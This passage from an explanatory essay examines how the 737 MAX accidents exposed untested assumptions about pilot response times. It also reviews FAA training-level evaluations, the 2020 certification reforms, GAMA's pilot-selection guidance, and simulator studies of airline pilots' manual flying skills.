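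On that flight MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back about three seconds after it stopped, roughly 12 seconds after it had started, and only partly corrected the movement. After a second MCAS movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer set to cutout. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

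None of the three crews carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first movement, as Boeing's reasoning required. The consequence for the safety assessment is easiest to see as a product:

chance of an accident = chance of the malfunction × chance that the crew fails to recover.

An assessment that relies fully on the pilots treats the last factor as practically zero, but on these flights it was two out of three. That figure is not a general rate, since investigators examined these flights because of the accidents.

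Cardosi and colleagues argue against replacing the zero with a measured error rate, like those used for valves or computer chips, because pilots vary far more than components do and results from one group may not apply to another. They also cite interviews with manufacturers and FAA staff, none of whom wanted to use human error probabilities in certification. Their objection to a precise figure is reasonable, but it does not justify assuming that every crew will succeed. A manufacturer can still test whether a design remains safe when the crew is slow or chooses the wrong checklist first.

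### How long pilots take to respond

Published figures on pilots' response times are scarce, partly because manufacturers treat their own data as proprietary. In simulations from the early 1980s, pilots facing an alert that required immediate action took two to three seconds to detect it, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to start doing it. This adds up to 8 to 11 seconds, more than half of it spent deciding.

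Cardosi and colleagues also collected figures for other situations:

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Alert requiring immediate action, early 1980s simulations | 8–11 seconds |
| Instruction from an early collision-avoidance system | 1–7 seconds |
| Similar instruction after 40 seconds' warning, with several instructions in the session | under 2 seconds |
| Autopilot unexpectedly levels off during a descent | 18 seconds on average, among the 7 of 16 pilots who assessed it correctly |
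| Bird strike with loss of thrust in both engines | 35 seconds (an assumption the NTSB used, without cited data) |

Pilots responded fastest when they had a warning and a clear instruction. The collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, so pilots have almost nothing to diagnose. Even with that system, the slowest responses in the early study took longer than the five seconds expected under an FAA manual.

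The autopilot case resembles the MAX accidents more closely. Air traffic control told the pilots to speed up and descend 5,000 feet at a rate of at least 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot levelled the aircraft instead, to keep it from flying too fast. Only seven of the 16 pilots understood the situation and reduced speed. The 18-second average covers only those seven, so it understates the difficulty. When the cockpit displayed a cue about the conflict between the pilot's settings and the autopilot, all the pilots responded appropriately.

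The participants came from a French aerospace engineering school and had 15 to 700 hours' experience with automated functions, so the result may not apply to airline crews. The improvement with the cue is probably more informative than the exact failure rate, because it suggests that many who failed lacked information rather than flying skill.

In another experiment in the review, by Au (2005), pilots who had no light to indicate the failure tended to fixate on the most prominent cue and carry out the checklist for it, whether or not it was the right one. For a MAX crew, a shaking control column or conflicting airspeeds could easily have been more prominent than a trim wheel that turned for ten seconds and then stopped.

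Cardosi and colleagues warn that simulator results are a best case because simulators leave out many things that affect performance in real flight. Response times also vary with the task, training, fatigue and workload. An 8-to-11-second figure for one aircraft in the early 1980s is therefore not a universal limit. Designers should expect some crews to take longer, particularly when several alerts go off at once.

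Boeing had its own evidence from a test scenario during the MAX's development, in which one of its test pilots took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a "catastrophic" result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the scenario, based on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

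The test pilot's ten-second reaction was well within the range from the early 1980s, and slow only compared with the immediate action Boeing assumed. The Ethiopian captain took slightly longer, and his aircraft survived the first MCAS movement, so a ten-second delay was not fatal in all conditions. But a single result like the test pilot's should have led Boeing to examine more closely how the outcome depended on delay.

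Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harshly critical of Boeing and the FAA. It lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times as one cause of the accidents, alongside technical design flaws, production pressure and poor oversight. The nonpartisan NTSB reached a similar but narrower conclusion, that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response.

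### The role of the crews

Boeing's assumptions had some basis. The earlier Lion Air crew faced the same fault and landed safely by using the procedure Boeing expected pilots to use. It is therefore reasonable to argue that better training or sharper flying could have saved the other two aircraft. The Lion Air crew that crashed never used the cutout switches to stop MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew used them but apparently reversed that step later.

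FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a five-member committee found the certification process effective but considered some of the assumptions behind it outdated. Congress later ordered a review of pilot response assumptions that had to account for differences in pilots' competence and training around the world.

The NTSB accepts that training and experience affect how pilots respond, but argues that designers should limit the consequences of human error. It cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which called for aircraft and procedures that make errors less likely and tolerate them better, especially wrong responses to a malfunction. Differences in training also count against Boeing's assumption, because a manufacturer that sells aircraft worldwide has to design for the pilots who will fly them, including the less experienced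 ones.

The successful flight also doesn't match the assumption very well. That crew needed several rounds of MCAS movement to recognise the problem, and the captain then switched the trim motor back on. They recovered because they had enough time to experiment. Their success after several attempts is good evidence that recovery was possible, but not that crews would recover immediately.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that pilots were uninformed about MCAS. Before the first accident, even a veteran 737 pilot was in effect untrained on that system. Knowing how to handle a runaway stabilizer helped only if the pilot recognised an MCAS malfunction as one.

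Boeing's fourth assumption was that pilots would follow memorised procedures, but in Au's experiment pilots misremembered steps even after identifying the failure correctly. A delayed retest could show how often pilots make such errors in the months between simulator sessions. To test the whole assumption, the retest would have to include the sensor failure and all its alerts, and the pilots should not know which failure was coming.

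### Seven recommendations and an unfinished law

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider the MAX safety assessments that had assumed immediate and correct pilot action, taking account of all possible alerts, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same for all other transport aircraft with US type certificates.
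3. Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to consider the second recommendation.
4. Develop sound methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Revise regulations and guidance to include those methods, and re-examine the assumptions that current guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that help pilots identify the most urgent problem.
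7. Require such tools on transport aircraft.

The first two deal with assessments that manufacturers have already made. The fourth and fifth would do more to prevent a repeat, because without an agreed method a manufacturer could add every alert to the simulator and still test too few pilots, or only pilots who know what to expect. The 2002 study had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely human error is in a given design, and that the qualitative methods were unsatisfactory.

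Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Part of the act is now section 44743 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*. It requires applicants for a new or amended type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, to show that they used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical validation method, and must take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts. The section covers airliners with 30 or more seats and their cargo versions.

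The duty to use realistic pilot response times takes effect only after the FAA completes several steps set out in notes in the U.S. Code. The FAA first had to start an expert review of pilot response assumptions within 30 days, including responses to failures that trigger several conflicting alerts. After the review, it had to report to Congress and then issue any regulations needed to carry out the recommendations it judged necessary for safety. The duty begins the day after the FAA issues those regulations. The Act sets no deadline for issuing them, so the duty can remain inactive for years.

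By late 2026 it still appeared to be inactive. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 15 September, lists twelve proposed rules and one final rule, none specifically on pilot response time. The broadest proposal would modernise the certification of transport aircraft. The FAA describes it as deregulatory and expects it to make certification faster and less expensive while maintaining or increasing safety.

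The Act also gave the FAA two years to write rules for safety assessments of significant changes to existing designs, with realistic pilot response times among the things to consider. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since September of that year, sets common criteria for assessing aircraft systems. It deals mainly with hidden equipment failures that become dangerous in combination with a second failure. The four NTSB recommendations it addresses date from 1999 to 2014, so they include none of the seven from 2019. One of the four does call for guidance to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions when they use new technology, and the FAA published guidance on this with the rule.

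According to Cardosi and colleagues, manufacturers' assumptions about pilot response times still lacked empirical validation in early 2024, and manufacturers did not have to supply data to support them. FAA evaluators could ask for data, but that is weaker than a rule with an agreed test method. That year, an FAA advisory subcommittee on human factors urged the agency to start research on advanced alerting systems as soon as possible and expected the project to take several years (FAA, 2024).

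Since 27 December 2022, the U.S. Code has barred the FAA from certifying a new transport aircraft design unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Applications made before 27 December 2020 are exempt, but separate provisions will require FAA-approved safety enhancements on MAX aircraft after the 737-10, the largest version, is certified. Congress also required manufacturers to disclose how automatic systems that can change an aircraft's flight path might fail. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed rules for this. An evaluator who knows about a system such as MCAS can at least ask how the manufacturer tested pilots' responses to its failure.

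Airlines could supply some of the missing evidence once an aircraft is in service. A committee advised the FAA and industry to give airlines the assumptions behind a safety assessment and use their feedback to check it. In its reply, FAA (2022) promised to evaluate existing regulations, policy and industry standards on how people and machines interact. Cardosi and colleagues recommend exploring ways to collect data on pilots' performance after an aircraft's approval. The Lion Air captain who recovered from the fault in 2018, on the flight before the aircraft crashed, had the kind of information this data collection would need. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system.

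## Pilots tested in an aircraft they have not been trained on

Airlines often fly several versions of one aircraft, and a pilot who trained on one version may have to fly another. In the United States, the FAA's Flight Standardization Board works out how much extra training the other version requires. One of its methods is to test how well pilots fly that version without any training on it.

The board tests untrained pilots to find out how much training airlines can safely leave out, whereas medical device manufacturers test untrained people because some of their users will be untrained.

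The FAA's non-binding *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (Advisory Circular 120-53C, 2025) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer names a familiar "base" aircraft and a new "candidate" aircraft and lists the differences between them. It also proposes which tests to run and how to interpret each possible result, and the FAA must agree to this plan before testing starts. The pilots must be trained, experienced and current on the base aircraft and have no training on the candidate.

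### Training levels A to E

The board assigns one letter to the training and another to the check that follows it. A rating of C/B, for example, means Level C training and a Level B check.

| Level | Training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | Oral, written or computer test on the system |
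| C | Practice on a device that reproduces individual systems | Check on a similar device |
| D | Practice of whole manoeuvres in real time, on a more advanced device or a basic full flight simulator | Partial proficiency check covering the differences |
| E | Practice in a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | Full proficiency check |

Pilots only have to understand a difference up to Level B, but from Level C they have to practise dealing with it. Level E can also mean that the aircraft needs its own type rating, the permanent entry on a pilot's certificate for a particular type of aircraft.

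The levels also involve assumptions about memory. Level A suits a difference obvious to the pilot, or one that would do no harm if the pilot forgot it, such as a new engine mount that vibrates more during descent. From Level C up, the FAA requires training devices partly so that pilots retain what they learn. But the standard tests measure performance either without training or after it, and do not require a delay before testing to see what pilots forget.

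### Tests before and after training

A manufacturer that expects Level A or B to be enough can start with T1. Each pilot takes a flight check in the base aircraft or its simulator, and then another in the candidate aircraft. The first check provides a baseline, since a pilot who flies a poor approach in both aircraft is probably not struggling because of the new design. If the pilots pass, the board assigns Level A or B. If they fail, it can assign neither, and the manufacturer generally has to go on to T2 and T3.

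T2 compares how the two aircraft handle. Pilots fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft and repeat them in the candidate, again without training on it. The board judges whether the pilots meet the required standard and how much harder the manoeuvres are in the candidate. After a pass, Level B, C or D is possible and testing moves to T3. After a fail, the candidate is assigned Level E and a separate type rating, and testing moves to T5.

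During these tests, a safety pilot supplied by the manufacturer may run the checklists, set up systems and sort out problems with procedures, but may not help with handling. This keeps mistakes such as a misplaced switch from affecting the measurement of how the aircraft flies. Because the pilot being tested has this help, a pass in T2 is weak evidence that untrained pilots could manage the whole aircraft alone.

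T3 comes after the manufacturer's proposed training. The pilots take a flight check and then fly realistic airline trips, with typical weather, routes and air traffic control. The board chooses failures for these trips based on how likely they are, what they could lead to and how soon pilots would discover and correct them. T3 is therefore the first test in the sequence that can cover a pilot's whole response, from noticing a failure to dealing with it. A pass sets the training at Level B, C or D. If the pilots fail because the training was inadequate, the manufacturer can revise the course and try again with different pilots. Repeated failure at Level D can lead to Level E.

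T5 validates a complete course for an entirely new type or for an aircraft that failed T2 or T3. Pilots take the course and a full proficiency check, and may then fly realistic trips as in T3. If they do badly, the manufacturer has to change the training or the check and would normally repeat the test.

Airline pilots must have made takeoffs and landings recently. T6 determines whether those made in one aircraft (the base) can count towards the requirement for a related aircraft with a different type certificate (the candidate). After refresher training in the base aircraft, pilots make at least three takeoffs and landings without the autopilot in the candidate aircraft, which they have not been trained on. If they perform well enough, the FAA can grant full or partial credit. Because of the refresher, T6 measures pilots near their best, but an airline pilot who later relies on the credit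 may not have had a refresher for months.

### The test for longer gaps between practice

The remaining test, T4, would be the natural place for a delayed retest. The board can recommend how often pilots should practise certain tasks, which is known as currency. For a critical emergency manoeuvre that differs between two versions, the period is typically six months. A manufacturer can ask for T4 if it wants a less restrictive schedule, for example because a simulator has become available since the board set the original schedule. If the test succeeds, the FAA accepts the new schedule as equally safe.

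The FAA prescribes no retention interval or comparison group for T4. A manufacturer that wants to extend the gap from six months to twelve could test one group of pilots after six months without practice and another after twelve. However, the board judges the result against criteria agreed beforehand, so the manufacturer can propose a delayed retest but does not have to. The FAA even allows T4 before the aircraft enters service, when few pilots have had time to forget what they learned.

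T4 has had little influence. The ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, described it as "rarely used" in *Flight Standardization Board T Tests* (2021) and suggested that the agency reconsider whether it was needed. The FAA kept it in the 2025 circular.

The FAA recognises that pilots can go too long without practising an emergency procedure. If a procedure is not part of every check, a pilot could pass check after check without performing it. The board may therefore set a separate period within which pilots must practise it, but the FAA does not say how the board should determine a safe period.

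### How the 737 MAX got Level B

Boeing made Level B training a design objective for the 737 MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Level B would let airlines move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX with a computer lesson instead of simulator training.

The board ran T2 and T3 in July and August 2016 to evaluate the course for pilots moving from the 737-800 to the 737-8, the first version of the MAX. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) lists the dates. An internal Boeing email from 16 August 2016, which was an exhibit at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, had the subject line "MAX Differences Training approved at Level B!!!!!"

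In the tests, pilots experienced the MAX's normal handling and the proposed course. The FAA's summary mentions neither MCAS nor a false angle-of-attack reading. The board's report contained no training requirements for MCAS until November 2020.

Comparing how the two aircraft handled was also a poor way to reveal the danger. If the sensors were working, MCAS would have activated only at a high angle of attack, and the better it worked, the less difference in handling the pilots would have noticed. The T2 result therefore supported the claim that 737-800 pilots could fly a working MAX, but it did not show how they would respond if MCAS failed. Boeing's own simulator test had also left out the faulty sensor, so it did not provide that evidence either.

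The 2025 circular is meant to close this gap. Under it, manufacturers of airliners with 30 or more seats should give the board the reasoning behind their assumptions about how pilots will respond to failures, and how quickly. This applies to hazards classed as "major" or worse when operational experience does not already cover the failure. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as major, so the board could now expect to see the reasoning behind such assumptions before deciding on the training.

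The choice of base aircraft also matters. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1960s design, but for training purposes the board compared it with its immediate predecessor. Cardosi and colleagues warn that comparing an aircraft with a single base aircraft, chosen by the manufacturer, can hide the combined effects of a pilot's experience on several versions. At the time of their review, the board was allowed, but not required, to consider those effects. The FAA now advises choosing a base aircraft that shows both the most significant differences and the changes accumulated over the design's lifetime.

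### How the training requirement changed

In March 2019, the month of the second accident, the board repeated T2 with revised flight control software and confirmed its 2016 result. It then ran T1 on another version and found that version equivalent for handling and pilot training. In April the FAA published a draft report that found the modified MCAS "operationally suitable" (World of Aviation, 2019). The draft called for ground lessons on MCAS and its failures but no simulator training (AVweb, *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*).

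The re-evaluation in September 2020 was broader, covering newer software, revised emergency checklists and all the proposed training. Airport Technology reported that the board worked with authorities from Canada, Brazil and the European Union, whose joint recommendations went into the draft report. The re-evaluation used crews of varied experience. The FAA had earlier planned to use about 15 pairs of pilots from around the world, all of whom had flown the MAX.

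This time the board required a full flight simulator. According to the aviation news service AIN (2020), the October draft required each pilot to see MCAS activate during a stall or an approaching stall and practise recovering. The FAA's final report in November also required training on scenarios in which one malfunction sets off several alerts. For a runaway stabilizer, instructors had to emphasise using the electric trim to reduce the force on the control column before switching the trim motor off. The Ethiopian crew had apparently switched it off while the aircraft was still trimmed nose down.

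The software changed between these decisions, so the board was not assessing exactly the same aircraft each time. But the changes were meant to make MCAS safer, and the training requirement still grew, most likely because the earlier evaluations had considered too narrow a range of failures. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) covers a separate review that addressed the broader problem. Its tasks included reviewing whether ordinary airline pilots could reasonably manage the redesigned system's failures.

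The 2020 pilots were very unlikely to be surprised by MCAS because it was already notorious. The evaluation could show whether the new training and checklists worked for pilots who knew about the problem, but it could not recreate the Lion Air crews' first exposure to it.

It is also uncertain how long the effects of the training last. Pilots must repeat the exercises on a runaway stabilizer and on unreliable airspeed, including a false high angle-of-attack reading, at least every 36 months. By Tatel's calculation, people who did not practise at all would lose nearly all their gain in accuracy well before then. Airline pilots should do better because they practise related skills in between, but the FAA's account of the re-evaluation does not mention a retest after 36 months or any other interval.

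### Few crews and undocumented judgments

Cardosi and colleagues interviewed ten FAA staff about the board's work, six of whom had chaired a board. They found that the tests usually involve two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots. The formula for the FDA's sample of 15 people shows how much such a small test can miss, if each crew counts as one participant:

| Share of crews who would fail | Chance of a failure among 2 crews | 3 crews | 5 crews | 15 crews |
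|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% | 79% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |

Testing three crews is therefore likely to reveal a problem that half of all crews would fail to handle, but has only an even chance of revealing one that a fifth would fail to handle.

Even when a crew fails, the board has to decide whether the cause was one weak pilot, poor cooperation between the two pilots or inadequate training. Cardosi and colleagues found that boards had relied entirely on expert judgment to decide when to discount a pilot as an outlier, and had not documented those decisions. If one of three crews fails and the board discounts that crew, the observed failure rate falls from a third to zero.

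The pass criterion for T2 has a similar weakness. It depends on the "degree of difficulty" of flying the candidate aircraft, but the FAA had not defined that term or explained how to assess it when Cardosi and colleagues reviewed the previous version of the circular, from 2013. The 2025 version still uses the phrase without defining it, and still lets the board decide whether a failure in T3 was due to an individual's "subpar or atypical" performance.

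Missing records make past decisions hard to check. In a 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737, the board acknowledges that it has no records of pilots' experience for any version it evaluated before the 737-10. Its records therefore cannot show how experienced the pilots in the 2016 test were. Several people Cardosi and colleagues interviewed also worried that the reasons for past decisions would be lost as board chairs retired.

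There is a good case for leaving the board some freedom, because a new radio panel and a new flight control system need different tests. A fixed programme would waste time on one or miss problems in the other. An advisory committee proposed that the FAA set the number of flights in advance for one type of evaluation, but Cardosi and colleagues argued that this would be counterproductive. With so few crews, somebody also has to judge whether a difference in performance comes from the aircraft or from the procedures of a pilot's airline. One chair wanted clearer pass and fail criteria but opposed a single cut-off score.

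These arguments support flexibility in choosing and interpreting tests, but they don't justify leaving the reasons unrecorded. Cardosi and colleagues recommend keeping the flexibility and building a collection of past decisions, with the methods and criteria behind them. A board could still discount a crew if it had to record its reasons, and later boards could check whether they were applying the same standard.

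Manufacturers and airlines also disagree about how often analysis can replace tests flown by pilots. In 2021, Airbus, Boeing and three other manufacturers wanted the FAA to accept analysis of existing data in more cases, including for training above Level B. Airline associations, the main American pilots' union and the training company CAE wanted this to remain an exception, partly because it would leave out ordinary airline pilots (ACT ARC). The FAA's 2025 circular is closer to the airlines' position. It generally reserves decisions based on analysis for Levels A and B, but a manufacturer may propose another plan if it would be equally safe.

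### Finding representative pilots

Manufacturers employ test pilots to find faults in new designs. These pilots have usually graduated from a test pilot school and flown many types of aircraft, and early in a programme they may be the only people qualified to fly the prototype. Their expertise makes them poor stand-ins for airline pilots. Cardosi and colleagues note that experts and novices process information differently and use different strategies to diagnose problems. A test pilot who has helped design a system also knows how it might fail.

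The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 therefore requires the board's tests of airliners to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, including pilots from foreign airlines. Cardosi and colleagues interviewed board members, who welcomed the airline pilots, but several had doubts about the foreign ones. The FAA does not control those pilots' training, so a board may not know what level of performance to expect or how to interpret a failure. Pilots from some cultures may be reluctant to admit difficulty. One study found that crews who spoke English as a second language responded more slowly to malfunctions because they had trouble understanding technical words in the handbook.

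Including foreign pilots makes the results vary more, which is a problem for a test with only three crews. But the differences between pilots are also a reason to include them. If technical English slows down some of the crews who will fly the aircraft, the manufacturer needs to know that before the aircraft enters service. With a larger sample, the board could include these pilots and still see a pattern.

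Manufacturers have since developed their own method for choosing pilots. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and called for a way to identify representative crews. This led to GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*, published in December 2025. The method is voluntary and covers the tests manufacturers use to show that a cockpit design suits its crews. These tests are separate from T1 to T6.

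GAMA recommends three to five crews, including any from the certification authority, and more than three when a design is particularly new or complex. Some of the pilots should have little more than the minimum flight hours needed for the aircraft, and others should have over 3,000. The sample should mix captains and first officers and, where practical, include people from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. Both pilots in a crew should come from the same airline, so that differences between airlines' procedures do not confuse the results.

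Airline pilots are the closest match to the eventual users, but GAMA allows substitutes when they are unavailable. With the authority's approval, a manufacturer may use its own production test pilots, who check newly built aircraft, if they have flown for an airline. Development test pilots with airline experience may also qualify, but not if they helped develop the design or prepare the test. The substitutes' airline experience may be years old, so using them loses some of the benefit of the method.

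GAMA wants participants trained before the test so that lack of training cannot explain their mistakes. This helps isolate design flaws but excludes pilots who have forgotten their training or never had any. GAMA also warns that training can bias the test if it dwells on one alert, because the crew will then expect that failure. In repeated tests, airline pilots who face one demanding failure after another may become tired, lose confidence, or later use a response from the test in their regular aircraft, where it could be wrong.

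The board had changed how it selected pilots by the time it evaluated the 737-10 in May and June 2026. According to the FAA's draft, the participants were two FAA captains, plus a captain and a first officer from each of the United States, Canada and Ireland. Their experience ranged from 2,600 to 35,000 (presumably flight hours), so even the least experienced pilot was well past the start of a career.

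The 737-10 evaluation also covered a new enhanced angle-of-attack system, which the board assessed in a simulator without motion. The board found self-study (Level A) sufficient for pilots moving to an aircraft with the system, but did not evaluate the move to an aircraft without it. In the 2021 dispute, manufacturers argued that moves to a more basic aircraft need no evaluation because initial training already covers the basic procedures, citing the loss of angle-of-attack indicators as an example. The airlines and the pilots' union replied that the more basic aircraft is often harder to fly, and that pilots used to automation may have lost some of their manual flying skill.

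## Airline pilots asked to fly without the automation

Airline pilots leave much of their flying to the autopilot, so they may gradually lose the ability to fly manually. Researchers can test for this by switching off the automation in a simulator and scoring how well pilots fly. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots this way in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center.

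All 16 pilots flew that aircraft for US airlines, seven as captains and nine as first officers. They volunteered and received an hourly fee. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the past year, but few practised flying without any automated help. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and steered by hand using the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer. Only two said they practised with the flight director off as well. All 16 had practised this a good deal in their early training.

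### Three levels of automation

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Casner and colleagues varied how much help they had:

- **Autopilot:** the automation flew a route stored in the flight management computer and set the engine power.
- **Flight director:** pilots steered by hand, following the flight director, while the automation still set the power.
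- **Raw data:** pilots had neither autopilot nor flight director and worked from the basic instruments.

To save time, the study used the autopilot only for the arrival. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course that the needle on the course indicator reached the end of its scale.

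A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, did any task the participant delegated but gave no advice and pointed out no problems. The results therefore show how pilots performed individually, and a normal crew might have caught some of the errors.

About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilot to classify their thoughts. Pilots answered 1 for thoughts about the task at hand, 2 for broader thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything unrelated to the flight.

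### Hand flying

The table gives the share of assignments on which pilots made an error. The localizer and glide slope are radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, the localizer horizontally and the glide slope vertically.

| Phase | Assignment | Autopilot | Flight director | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| | Speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
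| | Altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach | Localizer | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| | Glide slope | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| | Speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| | Altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach | Course | – | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| | Speed | – | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| | Altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

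On the approach, pilots flying on raw data made only six errors in 128 assignments. During the arrival, they made more errors by hand than with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots had trouble with the automatic power setting when they used it without the autopilot.

The only significant difference was in speed errors during the missed approach, a busy phase. In the paper's text, the error rate is higher with the flight director, but in its table the rate is higher on raw data. The table is probably right, because pilots also made more course and altitude errors on raw data in that phase.

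Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were largely intact, with some "rustiness". That conclusion fits the approach but is rather too favorable for the missed approach, where pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their assigned speeds. Their speed errors during the arrival were also large, averaging 42 knots, compared with 15 when they used the flight director.

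### Finding the way without a map

The flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position, shows it on a map and switches to the next leg of the route. In another part of the test, pilots had to navigate instead with VOR beacons, radio stations on the ground that they tune in one at a time. None of the 16 pilots still practised this.

They could still work the equipment. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, 15 flew to it without difficulty, and nobody made a speed error. The trouble came later:

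- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud.
- Four did not set the final approach course, and the same four passed at least two nautical miles east of the point where they were supposed to abandon the landing.
- Three others announced that point at least three nautical miles too early or too late.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
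- Six did not fly the published heading on the missed approach.

Only one pilot got through all three phases without an error. The pilots failed to keep checking the chart, working out where they were, and deciding what came next, which a pilot without a map display has to do mentally. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Casner and colleagues argue that forgotten VOR procedures cannot explain the errors, since nearly all the pilots could use the beacons.

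### Instrument failures without a warning

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots to instrument faults, then introduced three faults. They made the pilot's altimeter lag and skewed the pilot's heading indicator, but left correct instruments elsewhere in the cockpit. The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong.

| Pilots who... | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
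|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but they often failed to check other instruments or find the cause. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude.

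During the airspeed fault, 15 pilots made the right diagnosis and 15 set off the stick shaker, the stall warning that the 737 MAX crews also faced. Half of the pilots set it off between four and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power. This group would have received an excellent score on a test that recorded only the diagnosis.

Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training. They did no better than the others, possibly because airlines practise the same few failures and pilots come to recognise them.

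### Wandering thoughts

Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, 12% when they followed the flight director by hand, and 7% when they flew on raw data. Those whose minds wandered more did not make significantly more hand-flying errors.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.31, so differences in mind-wandering could statistically account for about 31% of the variation in errors. Mind-wandering during the session was more closely correlated (0.76) with the number of stall warnings a pilot set off during the airspeed fault.

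Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills in use, while the skills of those who think about something else fade. This is plausible, but the experiment measured mind-wandering on a single day in a simulator, whereas the proposed cause is a habit that would have developed over years. A pilot who was tired that day might have daydreamed more and made more errors. With only 16 pilots, the correlation for navigation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

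### The Munich studies

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich found a much clearer loss in hand flying. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from the same European airline. In the previous 30 days, the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6.

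The researchers wanted to avoid volunteers, who may be unusually skilled, so the airline assigned randomly chosen pilots to the experiment as part of their normal duties. Two captains called in sick, and volunteers replaced them. The pilots flew at night to match the early-morning landings on their normal schedules. After a missed approach, they lost the autopilot and flight director and had to land using raw instrument data.

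Licensing standards allow pilots to deviate from either radio beam by up to one dot on the display. Seven of the captains (26%) exceeded that limit at some point, compared with two of the first officers (7%). If the two groups were equally likely to fail, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But the captains also strayed more than twice as far from both beams on average as the first officers did, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

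The captains were also 20 years older than the first officers and flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the A320 the first officers flew. The captains had spent more of their last two simulator sessions on management decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by adding short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, for a total of 126 pilots. The sample probably includes many of the original 57, so the result is not fully independent. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the details of the four groups:

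| Group | Pilots | Average landings in past 30 days | Average years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

The strongest predictor of how well pilots flew manually was whether they flew short or long haul. If skill depended mainly on time since flight school, short-haul captains should have flown worse than long-haul first officers. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice mattered more than time since flight school or total flight hours.

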